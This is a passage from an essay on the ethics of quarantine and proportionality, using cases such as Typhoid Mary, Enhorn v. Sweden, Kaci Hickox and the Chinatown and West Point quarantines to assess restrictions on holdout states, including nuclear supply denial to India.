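People with a disease have often done nothing wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether self-defence covers threats from blameless people. Nozick imagined somebody throwing a man down a well, where he would crush the person at the bottom unless that person destroyed him with a ray gun. According to Wilkinson, Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks the person at the bottom may fire, and Jeff McMahan disagrees.

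Wilkinson mostly avoids this dispute by separating how a carrier caught the disease from what the carrier does next. If officials credibly tell him that he is a danger and explain how to avoid infecting people, and he refuses to follow their advice, he becomes responsible for the threat. Very young children cannot be responsible, but they also lack an adult's right to go where they like, so a parent may keep a child with rubella indoors.

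A state that inherited a dangerous plant from an earlier government is in much the same position as the carrier. It is not to blame for having the plant, but it is responsible for continuing to run it once others have shown it the danger and a way to reduce it. The members must have done both. If they keep their evidence secret or ask for repairs the holdout cannot afford, they have not yet given it a fair chance to stop being a threat.

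Self-defence does not justify restricting people who pose no threat. Wilkinson calls them innocent bystanders because they play no causal part in the danger, whatever their character. If officials quarantine a whole apartment complex after an exposure, some residents will probably be uninfected. If 10 of 100 residents carry the disease, self-defence could justify confining those 10, but confining the other 90 needs a different justification.

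Officials might answer that they foresee confining healthy people but do not intend to. This distinction is central to what philosophers call the doctrine of double effect. Wilkinson thinks it is unclear whether the doctrine applies, since officials certainly intend to confine each resident. Almost any harm would count as unintended if officials could choose how to describe it.

They might also say that confining a healthy resident is a reasonable mistake. Wilkinson compares this to convicting all 100 members of a crowd when 99 took part in killing a policeman and one tried to save him. Each is 99% likely to be guilty, but a court that convicted everybody would knowingly convict an innocent person.

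This seems right about the crowd, but it makes the size of the group oddly important. A health officer who confines one person with a 99% chance of being infectious makes a reasonable mistake if that person turns out to be healthy. If the officer confines 100 such people, at least one is probably healthy, and the defence appears to fail even though the evidence against each person is just as strong. The problem does not arise in most quarantines, because each person's chance of being infected is far lower, as it was during SARS.

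Wilkinson allows that officials might still justify mass quarantine by the amount of harm it prevents, or by a duty to do one's fair share in a common effort. But justifying it by the harm prevented would probably require a much larger benefit than self-defence would. An embargo on a holdout state raises the same difficulty, because most of its people have nothing to do with the dangerous plant. Refusing to supply parts for the plant is much easier to defend.

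### Quarantine for dangerous people in general

The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso extend the reasoning behind quarantine to crime. They believe nobody has the kind of free will needed to deserve punishment. Pereboom argued in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) that society may still detain dangerous criminals, for the same reason it may quarantine a blameless carrier of a deadly disease. Caruso developed this into a "public health-quarantine model", which also stresses preventing crime by addressing its social causes. On their view, since detainees do not deserve to suffer, the state must hold them no more harshly than safety requires, keep their conditions decent and try to rehabilitate them.

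Saul Smilansky objected in *Hard Determinism and Punishment* (2011) that decent conditions would not be enough. He argued that if detainees do not deserve to lose their freedom, the state must compensate them for the loss, and prisons would have to resemble luxury hotels. This "funishment", as he called it, would cost a great deal and deter few people, so crime would rise and the state would have even more people to house.

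Defenders can reply that society does not owe quarantined carriers a luxury hotel either. It owes them decent treatment, which costs far less than compensating them for everything they lose. But Smilansky is right that incentives matter more here than in ordinary quarantine. Hardly anyone would catch a dangerous disease for the accommodation, but some people might commit a crime if prison were pleasant enough, just as Warren's clients might leave the agency to get its discount. Because states can respond to such incentives too, there is reason to compensate a holdout for its disadvantage but not for everything it says it has lost, and to lift the restriction once it accepts the limits.

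### Compensation, reciprocity and a denied technology

Reciprocity, one of Upshur's four principles, resembles Nozick's compensation but has a different justification. Nozick's agency owes independents compensation because its ban leaves them worse off, whereas under reciprocity society owes people support because it asks them to give up liberty for others. Society should ideally offer that support when it makes the request, but Nozick's agency can impose its ban first and then compensate people who never agree to it.

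It is less clear what reciprocity requires for someone who refuses. The woman in the earlier example who will not stay at home has not chosen to give up anything, but if the health department detains her, she still loses ten days for other people's safety. It would be harsh to withhold food or wages because she objected. At the least, the department should give her what she needs to live decently while it holds her.

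The self-defence analogy supports giving less compensation to those responsible for a threat, since we don't normally compensate attackers for being stopped. Innocent bystanders have the strongest claim. In a holdout state, the government that refuses inspection may be responsible for the danger, but a cancer patient who needs isotopes from the banned reactor is not. The members should therefore try to get help to the patient, even if they owe the government little.

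The simplest form of help is money. Handfield tentatively suggests that a standard sum can be fair when the benefits of a right are easy to replace. A payment would suit a holdout that loses export earnings. It would not help the patient if nobody will sell her country isotopes. The government might also spend the money on another reactor.

Safe substitutes are closer to what Nozick's agency offers, since the agency replaces the independents' risky protection with its own. The members could supply isotopes or electricity in place of the reactor. Varden's complaint about the agency would then apply to the members, because the holdout would have to rely on the states that restricted it. The members could make this reliance easier to accept by using several suppliers and promising not to cut off deliveries over unrelated disputes.

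A general-purpose technology has too many uses to replace one by one, but the members could share what they produce with it. If they withhold advanced computers, for example, they could supply medicines designed on those computers. Nozick's principle would require this only where the holdout would otherwise be at a disadvantage. Reciprocity may support a more generous share if the holdout actually goes without the technology, because that makes the members safer.

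A holdout that wants no contact may turn down money, substitutes and shared benefits. Nozick would probably say that a fair offer is enough, though that leaves open whether the members have respected the refusal. The members should at least keep the offer open, since the holdout's patients may need the medicines later even if its current government does not want them.

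## Three individuals who refused: Mary Mallon, Enhorn v. Sweden and Kaci Hickox

The woman in the hypothetical example who refused to stay home could have gone back to work after ten days. Mary Mallon, a cook in New York, carried typhoid bacteria that no treatment could remove, and the city confined her for 26 years. Enhorn, a Swedish man with HIV, and Kaci Hickox, an American nurse who had treated Ebola patients, also refused what health officials asked of them, but in their cases the courts mostly ruled against the officials.

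### Mary Mallon

In late August 1906, typhoid fever broke out in a rented summer house at Oyster Bay, on Long Island, and six of the eleven people there fell ill. Typhoid bacteria leave the body in faeces and urine and often reach other people through food or water. The owner hired a sanitary engineer, George Soper, to find the source. In *Typhoid Mary*, Soper (1919) describes ruling out the water, the milk and some clams, and then learning that the family had hired a new cook about three weeks before the first illness.

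The cook, Mary Mallon, had already left. Soper found that she had worked for eight families in ten years and that typhoid had occurred in seven of them, with 26 cases and one death. She seemed healthy. Since heat kills the bacteria, he suspected food she had handled and not cooked afterwards, such as the ice cream with cut peaches she made at Oyster Bay.

Soper's evidence against Mallon had gaps. One family had employed her for three years before anyone fell ill, and the patient was a visitor thought to have caught typhoid elsewhere. Soper could not account for about two of the five years before Oyster Bay. He had good reason to suspect her, but only laboratory tests could show that she carried the bacteria.

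Mallon refused to give samples. According to the history site Brewminate, she chased Soper into the street with a carving fork the first time he approached her. The second time, she told him she had helped nurse a sick household in Maine and that her employer had rewarded her for it. Her disbelief was understandable at the time. *Invisible epidemics*, an article on infection without symptoms, explains that the microbiologist Robert Koch had once held that a microbe that causes a disease should not turn up in healthy people. Most people first heard of healthy carriers through newspaper reports about Mallon.

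In March 1907 New York City's Department of Health took Mary Mallon to a hospital by force. Its laboratory found large numbers of typhoid bacteria in her stools, though not always. It found none in August, for instance, or for about a month from mid-September. Her detention began as quarantine, because the department only suspected she was infected, and became isolation once the tests confirmed she was a carrier. The early medical article *Bacilli Carriers and Their Relation to Public Health* reports that every treatment failed, so her isolation had no natural end. The department moved her to North Brother Island, in the East River.

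Mallon went to court, arguing that she had committed no crime, had received no hearing and was apparently serving a life sentence. Justice Erlanger ruled against her on 16 July 1909. *The Budapest Congress* (1909), a news column in a medical journal, reports that he expressed sympathy but said that the court had to protect the community. He left her free to apply again or to ask for a referee to take testimony. That year she asked a reporter why she should "be banished like a leper", in a letter quoted by the vaccine alliance Gavi.

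In 1910, soon after the department got a new head, it released her after she promised not to cook for others and to report regularly. According to *Typhoid Mary Has Reappeared* (The New York Times, 1915), she came back after about three months to complain that she had lost her livelihood and that the city was responsible. Somebody found her a job as a laundress, but she soon disappeared.

Soper linked Mallon to three probable cases in 1914. Early in 1915, typhoid struck 25 people at the Sloane Hospital for Women in New York, where she was cooking under the name Mrs Brown. The health department sent her back to the island, and she died there in 1938. Soper put her total at 51 infections in ten outbreaks and suspected there were more. The introduction to a reprint of the article in The New York Times gives 47 infections and three deaths.

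### Did New York have to confine her?

Protecting people from typhoid is a legitimate aim, and keeping Mallon on an island served it. The first confinement is harder to defend at the necessity step. Detaining her for tests was reasonable, since she had refused them and people were falling ill. But once the department had the results, it knew she was dangerous mainly when she prepared food, so it could have offered her the same terms in 1907 that it offered in 1910.

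That she later broke those terms might suggest they would have failed in 1907 too, but the department could not have known that then. It did have grounds for doubt, since Mallon denied that she was a carrier and so had little reason to guard against infecting others. This may meet the standard of Childress and colleagues, who ask officials only for a reasoned belief that milder measures would fail. But it is weak grounds for confining her for three years, and Erlanger's reported reasons concern the danger she posed, not whether a ban on cooking would have removed it.

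New York's treatment of other carriers also counts against Mallon's first confinement. According to Medical Xpress (2020), the city had about 400 other known healthy carriers at the time of her trial, but it did not imprison any of them for years as it did Mallon. If being a carrier was the danger, confining only Mallon was badly under-inclusive.

Soper answered this by telling The New York Times that other carriers should stay free if they would "act intelligently", which makes cooperation the relevant difference. Medical Xpress instead attributes Mallon's treatment to her being a poor, unmarried Irish immigrant. Prejudice may well explain part of her first confinement, but it is a less convincing explanation of the second. Time magazine reported that the city also sent Frederick Moersch, an elderly carpenter and typhoid carrier, to an island in the East River after 58 people caught the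 disease through an ice cream parlour where he helped. Like Mallon, he had promised not to work around food.

The ban on cooking was a narrow measure, much like technology denial. It depended on Mallon keeping her word, and keeping it meant earning less. She did find other work, but Newsday notes that cooking paid more than other household jobs, and Soper says she was skilled enough to command high wages. Nobody seems to have made up the difference. On Nozick's principle, the city owed her at least that much, because it had barred her from her trade to make others safer.

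Higher pay might not have stopped Mallon from cooking, because she still thought the accusation was false. But it would have removed one reason to return to it, and paying her a cook's wage to work as a laundress was surely cheaper than keeping her on an island.

The department had much stronger grounds for confining Mallon by 1915. She had broken the narrower restriction by cooking in a hospital under a false name, after officials had told her of the danger. On Wilkinson's account of blameless carriers, she was now responsible for the threat, whatever she had believed in 1907. Confining her again was justified at least for a time, but whether 23 years was justified depends on what else the department could have done.

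For instance, it could have given her a supervised, properly paid job in a laundry whose managers knew who she was and checked on her every week. It could also have warned the employment offices that placed cooks. She might still have slipped away and taken another name, so these measures would have been less safe than keeping her on the island. The necessity step therefore does not rule out confinement there, which must be judged at the balancing step.

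Soper attributed 24 infections to the five years before her arrest, or about five a year. If typhoid killed one patient in ten, the rate given in the introduction to the reprint, that is roughly one death every two years. This was far too much harm for the city to let her go on cooking. But if a supervised job would have prevented four-fifths of it, the decision to confine her is much closer, because confinement would have taken nearly all her freedom to prevent one more infection a year and one more death a decade.

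### Enhorn v. Sweden

Eie Enhorn learned in 1994 that he had HIV, which was then usually fatal, and that he had already passed it to a younger man. On 1 September a county medical officer gave him instructions under Swedish law that left him otherwise free to live as he liked. He had to tell sexual partners about the virus, use a condom, avoid drinking so much that he put others at risk, inform doctors and dentists, and keep his medical appointments.

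Enhorn kept four appointments that autumn and missed five. In February 1995 the medical officer asked a court to isolate him in a hospital, and the court agreed to up to three months. It kept extending the order by six months at a time until December 2001. Enhorn ran away five times, once for two years. The order was in force for almost seven years, but the hospital held him for almost one and a half of them.

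In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Sweden had violated his right to liberty, and awarded him 12,000 euros in damages. The European Convention on Human Rights allows states to detain people to prevent the spread of infectious diseases, but the Court had decided very few cases of this kind. It set two criteria:

1. The spread of the disease must be dangerous to public health or safety.
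2. Detention must be the last resort, because the authorities have considered less severe measures and found them insufficient.

If either criterion stops being met, the detention loses its basis.

Nobody disputed that HIV met the first criterion. On the second, the Swedish government said it had tried voluntary measures in the five months before the first order. It also pointed to Enhorn's personality, his sexual history, his escapes and his refusal to work with the hospital staff. But it gave the Court no example of a milder measure it had considered in the following seven years.

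The judges compared Enhorn's behaviour with his original instructions. He had missed appointments, and during one escape he had failed three times to tell medical staff about his infection. During the two-year escape he had needed treatment twice and told staff both times. The medical officer thought Enhorn needed a psychiatrist, but had never included this in the instructions. The officer had also never told him to stop drinking altogether or to get treatment for alcohol abuse. Above all, there was no sign that Enhorn had infected anybody or had any sexual relations while at large.

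Enhorn's escapes in effect tested the milder measure that Sweden was supposed to consider. It was a poor test, because officials can't easily observe a man in hiding and an infection may go undiagnosed or untraced. A psychiatrist who examined him said that anyone predicting his behaviour could only guess, but thought his years at large were the best evidence available. The Court was right to give those years weight, since the government had little other evidence of what he would do if released.

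Requiring officials to have "considered" milder measures is less demanding than requiring them to try each one first. *Defining the grounds for compulsory isolation of a patient*, in the Health and Human Rights Resource Guide, quotes World Health Organization guidance on drug-resistant tuberculosis that allows compulsory isolation only after all voluntary measures have failed. Sweden lost *Enhorn* under the easier standard because it could not show that it had looked for an alternative. In *Wall v Sweden*, as summarised by Mental Health Law Online, the detention of an alcoholic was lawful partly because the authorities had continuously considered less severe measures.

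Sweden also had trouble showing that the order was suitable. Judge Costa, who agreed with the result, pointed out that Enhorn was free for more than three-quarters of the period and that nobody seemed to have searched very hard for him. Costa asked why the state left Enhorn at large if he was so dangerous, and why it kept extending the order if there was no established risk.

Part of the explanation may be that the government had two aims. It wanted to stop Enhorn from infecting people, but it also described the confinement as a way to change his attitude and lifestyle, so Dawson's problem of the changing aim arises here too. Enhorn's refusal to see the hospital's psychiatrist was an obvious reason to continue the confinement if the aim was to improve his attitude, but if the aim was to prevent infection, it mattered only as evidence of what he would do with a partner.

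The Court added that Sweden had failed to strike a fair balance between preventing infection and Enhorn's liberty. Judge Cabral Barreto would have left this out. He feared that weighing the two would give governments some latitude over detention, when they should have to show that it was necessary. Costa objected that the Court never said what the less severe measures were. He would have named the original instructions. Without that detail, other governments know that they must consider alternatives, but not which ones a court would expect.

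### Kaci Hickox

Kaci Hickox, an American nurse, treated Ebola patients in Sierra Leone in 2014 as a volunteer for Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity. *State Quarantine Powers Under the Constitution* (Gostin and Friedman, 2014) reports that when she came back, New Jersey held her for three days in a tent on hospital grounds, then let her return to Maine, which quarantined her at home. She had no symptoms and had repeatedly tested negative.

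Maine asked a court to approve a full quarantine. On 31 October, Judge Charles LaVerdiere refused and set lighter conditions until a full hearing. Hickox had to accept daily monitoring by health officials, coordinate her travel with them and tell them at once if she developed symptoms. The judge found that Maine had not proved "by clear and convincing evidence" that the limits it wanted on her movements were necessary to protect others from infection. American courts use this standard to decide whether someone is dangerous enough to confine. It is stricter than the ordinary civil standard but less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

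The medical evidence strongly favoured Hickox, because people with Ebola can infect others only once they have symptoms. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sorted travellers from the affected countries into four levels of risk. A health worker who had treated patients in protective equipment was normally classed as at "some risk". An official would check such a person's temperature and other signs at least once a day and follow up by phone. Officials had to assess the individual before imposing further limits, such as keeping them off public transport.

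Quarantine would have served the state's aim if Hickox had fallen ill, but its wider effects might have been harmful. Gostin and Friedman, who opposed the state quarantines, cite an estimate that West Africa needed at least 5,000 foreign health workers. They argue that the prospect of quarantine would deter volunteers, prolong the epidemic and so increase the danger to Americans. They do not measure this effect, but a state would overlook it if it considered only one returning nurse.

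At the necessity step, monitoring was nearly as effective as quarantine, but not quite, because Hickox might have developed a fever in a shop a few hours before her next check. Maine could have used this small gap to defend the quarantine if only an equally effective alternative counted. LaVerdiere instead asked whether the extra limits were necessary to protect people. This is closer to Kass's version of the test, in which a less restrictive measure qualifies if it does not significantly reduce the benefit. That seems the better approach, because confinement nearly always adds a little safety, and a test that required equal effectiveness would therefore allow almost any form of it.

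Governor Paul LePage objected in *Judge Issues Order Regarding Ebola* (Maine Governor's Office, 2014) that Hickox had refused to cooperate, though he said the state would obey the order. Her refusal is weak evidence that she was dangerous. A person who rejects an excessive restriction may accept a reasonable one, and officials cannot find out until they offer it.

### Who has to be trusted, and who checks

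In all three cases, officials needed evidence both that the person was dangerous and that a lighter measure would not contain the danger. New York had evidence that Mallon was dangerous by the end of 1907, but it had no evidence that a lighter measure would fail until 1915. Sweden showed that HIV was dangerous but did little to show that its instructions to Enhorn were not enough. Gostin and Friedman note that American law makes the same distinction. The state cannot detain a patient for having tuberculosis alone; it must also show that the patient will not comply with treatment voluntarily.

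They also think it unlikely that a state must pay tuberculosis patients to comply, even when the alternative is detention. On that view, New York could lawfully have refused to top up Mallon's wages. Reciprocity requires more than this, and so does a sensible reading of the necessity step, because a government has not really exhausted the less restrictive measures if it could make one work by paying for it.

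Regular review is meant to prevent confinement from continuing after the reasons for it have gone. Soper wrote in 1919, four years into Mallon's second confinement, that she had no prospect of release. Enhorn had a review every six months, yet the order remained in force for almost seven years. At a hearing in April 1999, the medical officer himself described signs of improvement. Enhorn had accepted that he had infected the younger man and agreed to sign a treatment plan and see two doctors of his own choice. The court still extended the order, partly because he continued to refuse help from the hospital's staff.

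That was a missed opportunity, because Enhorn had told a psychiatrist from outside the hospital that he would like to keep talking voluntarily, but not as part of a plan with the medical officer and the ward, since he would be ashamed to give up his fight. He objected largely to the people in charge, much as some holdouts object more to rule by others than to the limits themselves. A review of whether a less restrictive measure would now work could have put him under the care of a doctor he trusted. The same question is worth asking about a holdout state that rejects the members' inspectors but might admit inspectors from a neutral country.

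When somebody breaks a narrow measure, officials have a reason to tighten it, but the strength of that reason depends on what the person did. Mallon went back to the activity that spread the disease, while Enhorn mostly broke the rules that let officials keep track of him. Missing an appointment infects nobody, but it leaves officials unable to tell whether he is following the other rules. The natural response is to get that information another way, by visiting him at home or letting him report to someone else, and to confine him only if that fails or there is evidence of real danger. Similarly, a state that files a report late gives the members less reason to cut off supplies than one that sends a shipment to a secret weapons plant.

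Even a serious breach doesn't justify the harshest measure forever. New York went from relying on Mallon's promise to confining her for life, without trying any intermediate measure. A better arrangement would set out in advance the consequences of each kind of breach and how the person can get the restriction eased. For example, Mallon could have earned supervised work off the island by accepting regular tests and keeping to a laundry job for a year. If she had then gone back to a kitchen, the department could have returned her to the island with a much stronger case for keeping her there.

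## A whole district closed: the San Francisco plague quarantine of 1900

San Francisco's health officials had only a neighbourhood to suspect, unlike New York's officials seven years later, who knew which cook they wanted to stop. On 6 March 1900 the body of Chick Gin, a 41-year-old Chinese-American worker, turned up in the basement of a Chinatown hotel, and a city doctor noticed strange lumps on it. According to Lawler's *When bubonic plague first struck America, officials tried to cover it up* (2020), the city's Board of Health immediately quarantined Chinatown. The Science History Institute's *San Francisco's Plague Years* reports that the city confined 20,000 people without waiting for Joseph Kinyoun, the federal quarantine officer, to identify the bacterium.

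The board lifted this first quarantine within three days. In May, officials tried two more restrictions on Chinese residents, and a federal court stopped both.

### The inoculation order

On 18 May the board resolved that plague existed in the city. Three days later Walter Wyman, the federal surgeon general, telegraphed Kinyoun that transport companies must refuse to carry "Asiatics" who had no certificate from him. To get one, Chinese residents had to accept an injection of Haffkine's prophylactic, an early plague vaccine. They could still go anywhere inside San Francisco without it.

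Wong Wai, a Chinese resident, sued on behalf of the city's 25,000 or so Chinese inhabitants. San Francisco's other 325,000 residents could come and go freely. Judge Morrow (1900), in *Wong Wai v. Williamson*, pointed out that officials had not declared any house or block infected, and that their rule applied regardless of where a person lived or whether he had been near the disease. It even applied to Chinese people born in the United States. The officials' lawyer suggested that Chinese people caught plague more easily than others, but offered no evidence.

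Morrow thought the medical objection even more serious. Wyman's own instructions reserved the vaccine for people who had not yet been exposed to the disease, such as someone about to enter an infected place, because it could kill someone already infected. Kinyoun and the board were requiring it of people leaving a city the board had declared infected. Wyman recommended a different treatment for people who might already have been exposed, and he did not mention the vaccine in his telegram.

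The order therefore failed at suitability, the second step of proportionality review, so there was no need to ask whether a less restrictive measure would have worked. On 28 May, Morrow's injunction barred the officials from inoculating Chinese residents against their will or confining them to the city.

### Twelve blocks

The same day, the board instead asked the city's supervisors to declare Chinatown infected, and on 29 May it ordered a quarantine of the district "until further notice". The order covered twelve blocks between Broadway and California Street. PBS describes an eight-foot wall of cement blocks and barbed wire. Estimates of the number of people inside ranged from 10,000 to 20,000.

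The board's evidence was nine deaths in about three months, and it had no living patient to present. Four medical experts, including Kinyoun, attributed the deaths to plague, and the board said that microscopic examination and animal tests had confirmed this.

Jew Ho, who ran a grocery at 926 Stockton Street, sued because customers from outside the district could no longer reach him. He also alleged that officials kept out doctors hired by Chinese residents but let other residents' doctors come and go. San Francisco Attorney Magazine says more than 150 policemen stopped food and supplies from crossing the barriers, although the judge wrote that the residents were still obtaining food.

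The same judge heard the case and, in *Jew Ho v. Williamson et al* (Morrow, 1900), ended the general quarantine on 15 June for two reasons.

Morrow's first reason was that the quarantine could make an epidemic worse. Health officers normally close the house, ship or railway carriage where somebody is ill, so that the disease reaches as few people as possible. The board had fenced off a whole district and let everyone inside mix freely, including people from the houses where it said plague had broken out. If the disease was there, he reasoned, 10,000 people were now more likely to catch it.

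His second reason was the route of the fence. The order named streets, so on paper it applied to everyone between them. But on Jew Ho's block of Stockton Street, the line ran behind two properties belonging to people of another race, leaving them outside. The officials explained that Chinese people might infect one another. The judge found this explanation insufficient and held that the board had enforced the order "with an evil eye and an unequal hand", a phrase from an earlier Supreme Court case about Chinese laundries. Both this ruling and *Wong Wai* relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees everyone in the United States the equal protection of the laws.

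### A judge who was wrong about the plague

Several doctors swore that there had never been any plague in Chinatown, and Morrow believed them. He still refused to rule on whether there had been, because the board's doctors disagreed and he thought a health board should act on a mere suspicion of infectious disease without waiting for every physician to be convinced.

That restraint mattered because the plague was real. By 1904 San Francisco had recorded 121 cases and 119 deaths. In 1900 many people found it hard to accept that the city had plague, and Engelmann's *Plague of Kinyounism. Caricatures of Bacteriology in 1900 San Francisco* describes how critics ridiculed Kinyoun's costly methods. A judge who had ruled on the bacteriology might have forbidden any quarantine. Morrow's injunction let the board close any building it had reason to think infected, so his mistake about the plague did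 little damage.

The judge was probably also wrong about how the disease spread, as was the board. Rothstein explains that people catch bubonic plague from the bites of rodent fleas, and that only the rarer pneumonic form passes through the air from person to person. Crowding was therefore less dangerous than the judge supposed. But the closure was a poor measure if fleas spread the disease, too, because a wall does not stop rats, and people who cannot leave a district cannot get away from its fleas.

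### Reading the boundary

A court can examine a restriction's boundary more easily than the motives of the officials who drew it. If the restriction is meant to contain a hazard, its boundary should roughly follow the hazard. The court can then check whether it covers people who pose no danger, and whether it leaves out people who pose the same danger as those it was meant to cover.

The quarantine boundary around Chinatown was over-inclusive. The board claimed plague deaths in no more than seven or eight of the twelve blocks. If each of the nine people who died had exposed twenty others, that would make 180 people, or less than 2% of the 10,000 whom the board confined. The board also conceded that it did not know whether Jew Ho had ever been exposed. Because no board could know this about 10,000 people, Morrow counted it as a weakness in the case for confining them rather than a flaw in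 the board's paperwork.

The boundary was also under-inclusive because it left out the two properties on Stockton Street. A court that cared only about equal treatment could have told the board to extend the boundary to confine those households too. That would have ended the discrimination but made the over-inclusion slightly worse. Closing only suspected houses, whoever lived in them, dealt with both problems.

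A boundary can also be evidence that the stated aim is a pretext for a different one. *Wong Wai* cited an earlier San Francisco case about pretext, *Ho Ah Kow v. Nunan* (1879). The city had ordered jailers to cut every prisoner's hair to one inch, and the sheriff cut off a Chinese prisoner's queue, a long braid whose loss was a disgrace to him. The city called this a health rule, a claim Justice Field described as "notoriously a mere pretense". He noted that the board of health, which was responsible for health in the jail, had not made the rule, and that a prisoner's health would rarely require so short a cut.

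The evidence of pretext in Chinatown was weaker. The quarantine line followed race more closely than deaths, and the board adopted it on the day it lost the first court case. But the board faced a real epidemic, and its members may have sincerely believed that Chinese people were the danger. Morrow did not need to settle this, because a racial boundary was unlawful whether the board was hiding its aim or merely prejudiced. Under-inclusion alone does not prove pretext. The British judges who struck down the order against Bank Mellat accepted that its aim was genuine.

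Somebody also has to complain about the boundary. In a Louisiana case that Rothstein describes, the state health board closed off seven parishes because of an epidemic. A steamship company sued to recover its costs, alleging that the board had applied the rule only to 408 Italian immigrants on a single French ship. In 1902 the Supreme Court upheld the board's power, and neither the majority nor the dissent discussed equal protection. Rothstein suggests this was perhaps because the company had sued and the passengers had not. Exporters may likewise complain about sales lost to an embargo on a holdout state, while nobody speaks for the people who needed the goods.

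Even a clear court victory may change little at first. On 16 June, the day after the second ruling, Wong Wai tried to board a steamer to Eureka, in northern California, but the steamship company's agents turned him away. According to the follow-up ruling in *Wong Wai v. Williamson*, four other Chinese residents could not travel that day without a certificate from Kinyoun.

### West Point, 2014

In August 2014, during the Ebola epidemic, the Liberian government closed West Point, a seaside slum of 60,000 to 120,000 people in the capital, Monrovia. The government planned to keep it closed for 21 days, the longest incubation period for Ebola, so that the disease would die out inside. According to Rothstein, President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf reportedly ordered the closure at the army's urging, against the advice of foreign experts and her own health officials.

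Soldiers put up razor wire without warning. Many residents worked elsewhere in the city and lost their income, while the price of food and water doubled almost at once. There was little treatment for malaria and other illnesses, and hardly anyone was looking for new Ebola cases to isolate. When young men threw rocks and stormed the barricades, the police fired live bullets, and stray ones killed a fifteen-year-old boy who had gone out to buy tea and bread for his aunt. Other residents tried to bribe their way past the soldiers. The government lifted the closure after ten days.

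The boundary here did not follow race, but it followed the disease no better, since Ebola was already present elsewhere in Monrovia. Morrow's objection applies again, because angry crowds inside the wire brought people into closer contact. It applies better to Ebola than to bubonic plague because Ebola spreads through the body fluids of sick people. North of the city, soldiers used a lighter measure, checking the papers and temperature of people who wanted to pass and letting some through.

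Nigeria contained its own Ebola outbreak, with eight deaths, by tracing each patient's contacts. But Rothstein stresses that it had substantial resources, including trained staff and laboratories that could test for the virus within hours. Liberia had only 51 doctors before the epidemic. A government without the means to find the sick may be tempted to fence off a whole area instead, because most of the burden falls on the people inside.

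Force can also deprive officials of information they need. According to Literary Hub's *Inside San Francisco's Plague-Ravaged Chinatown, c. 1900*, some residents hid from health workers to avoid vaccination and concealed the bodies of plague victims. The board then had fewer bodies to examine and knew less about which houses to close.

### When a few laboratories endanger everyone else

Suppose a holdout state has 200 biological laboratories, and treaty members have good evidence that three of them handle dangerous pathogens unsafely. The obvious measure is to stop supplying those three. The staff of the other 197 are much like Wilkinson's innocent bystanders, and self-defence gives no one a reason to restrict innocent bystanders.

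The members may reply that any of the 197 could pass equipment on to the three. San Francisco's board similarly claimed that Chinese people might infect one another, but its argument failed because a person's race did not show whether he had been near a patient. The members' argument could be better, because a government can order any laboratory on its territory to hand over a machine. A laboratory's country may therefore indicate risk in a way that race did not. The members would still need evidence of this, such as earlier diversions or a law that lets the government seize equipment. Even then, the wider ban should cover only goods that the three laboratories could use. Country-wide limits on AI chips need the same kind of justification.

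The case is harder when the members know that some laboratories are dangerous but can't tell which. A broad restriction is then easier to defend, but only while they are trying to find out. If the government refuses to let anyone look, the restriction may have to last longer. A hospital that needs the same supplies is hardly to blame for that refusal, so the members should keep looking for ways to clear individual laboratories, such as by inviting them to accept inspection on their own.

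The members should also ask whether isolating the laboratory would put its neighbours in more danger. A laboratory that can't import air filters or consult foreign specialists may be more likely to leak, and the neighbours would be the first to fall ill. Some safety equipment is dual-use, since better filters might also let the laboratory attempt riskier work. Vaccines and treatment for people living nearby are much less of a problem, and the members should keep supplying them.

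Two American model laws cited by Rothstein give a fair idea of what else people in quarantine are owed. Both require adequate food, clothing, shelter and medical care, as well as a means of communicating with people outside. One also requires officials to keep the infected apart from the merely exposed, and to release people as soon as they no longer pose a substantial risk. The quarantines of Chinatown and West Point fell far short of these standards. During the 2003 SARS epidemic, affected countries found they also had to replace lost wages and protect people's jobs, because otherwise many who felt well would have gone to work.

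The residents may also need a way to check the evidence against them. Morrow allowed a doctor chosen by a Chinese association to attend any future autopsy in a suspected plague case. The members could similarly let the holdout's scientists examine the samples or records used to justify a restriction.

One reason to require officials to pay for everyone they quarantine is that the expense discourages them from closing a whole district when they could close nine houses. Feeding 10,000 people for three weeks takes 210,000 daily rations, while feeding nine households of ten people takes 1,890.

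## Nuclear supplies to states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty: India and North Korea

Nuclear suppliers have usually refused to sell certain goods, such as uranium, reactors and the equipment for making reactor fuel, to states that refused inspection, whereas San Francisco's health board quarantined a neighbourhood. India faced such restrictions, in varying forms, from 1974 to 2008. Restrictions on North Korea began with a similar list of goods in 2006, but by the end of 2017 the UN Security Council had extended them to seafood, textiles and most of the country's other exports.

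### What a state gives up by staying out

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states began to sign in 1968, divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and all others. The text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material. Under these safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and accounts of the material to check that nobody diverts it to bombs.

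In return, Article IV recognises the right of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy and to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information. A non-party has no such claim, but the treaty does not forbid members to trade with it. Under Article III, they may sell nuclear material and equipment to a state without recognised weapons status as long as the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. Read on its own, Article III seems to let a non-party buy an inspected reactor while it runs an uninspected one. Much of the dispute over India was about whether suppliers should allow that.

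*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states. Four are outside the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left.

### India under denial

In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their first guidelines, published in 1978, required buyers to accept safeguards on the goods supplied. The United States passed a stricter law the same year, which required buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. According to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, civil nuclear cooperation between the United States and India stopped for more than 25 years.

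The group adopted the stricter condition in 1992. India would not open its weapons sites, so it could no longer buy reactors or fuel from the group's members, except under older contracts or to keep an existing reactor running safely.

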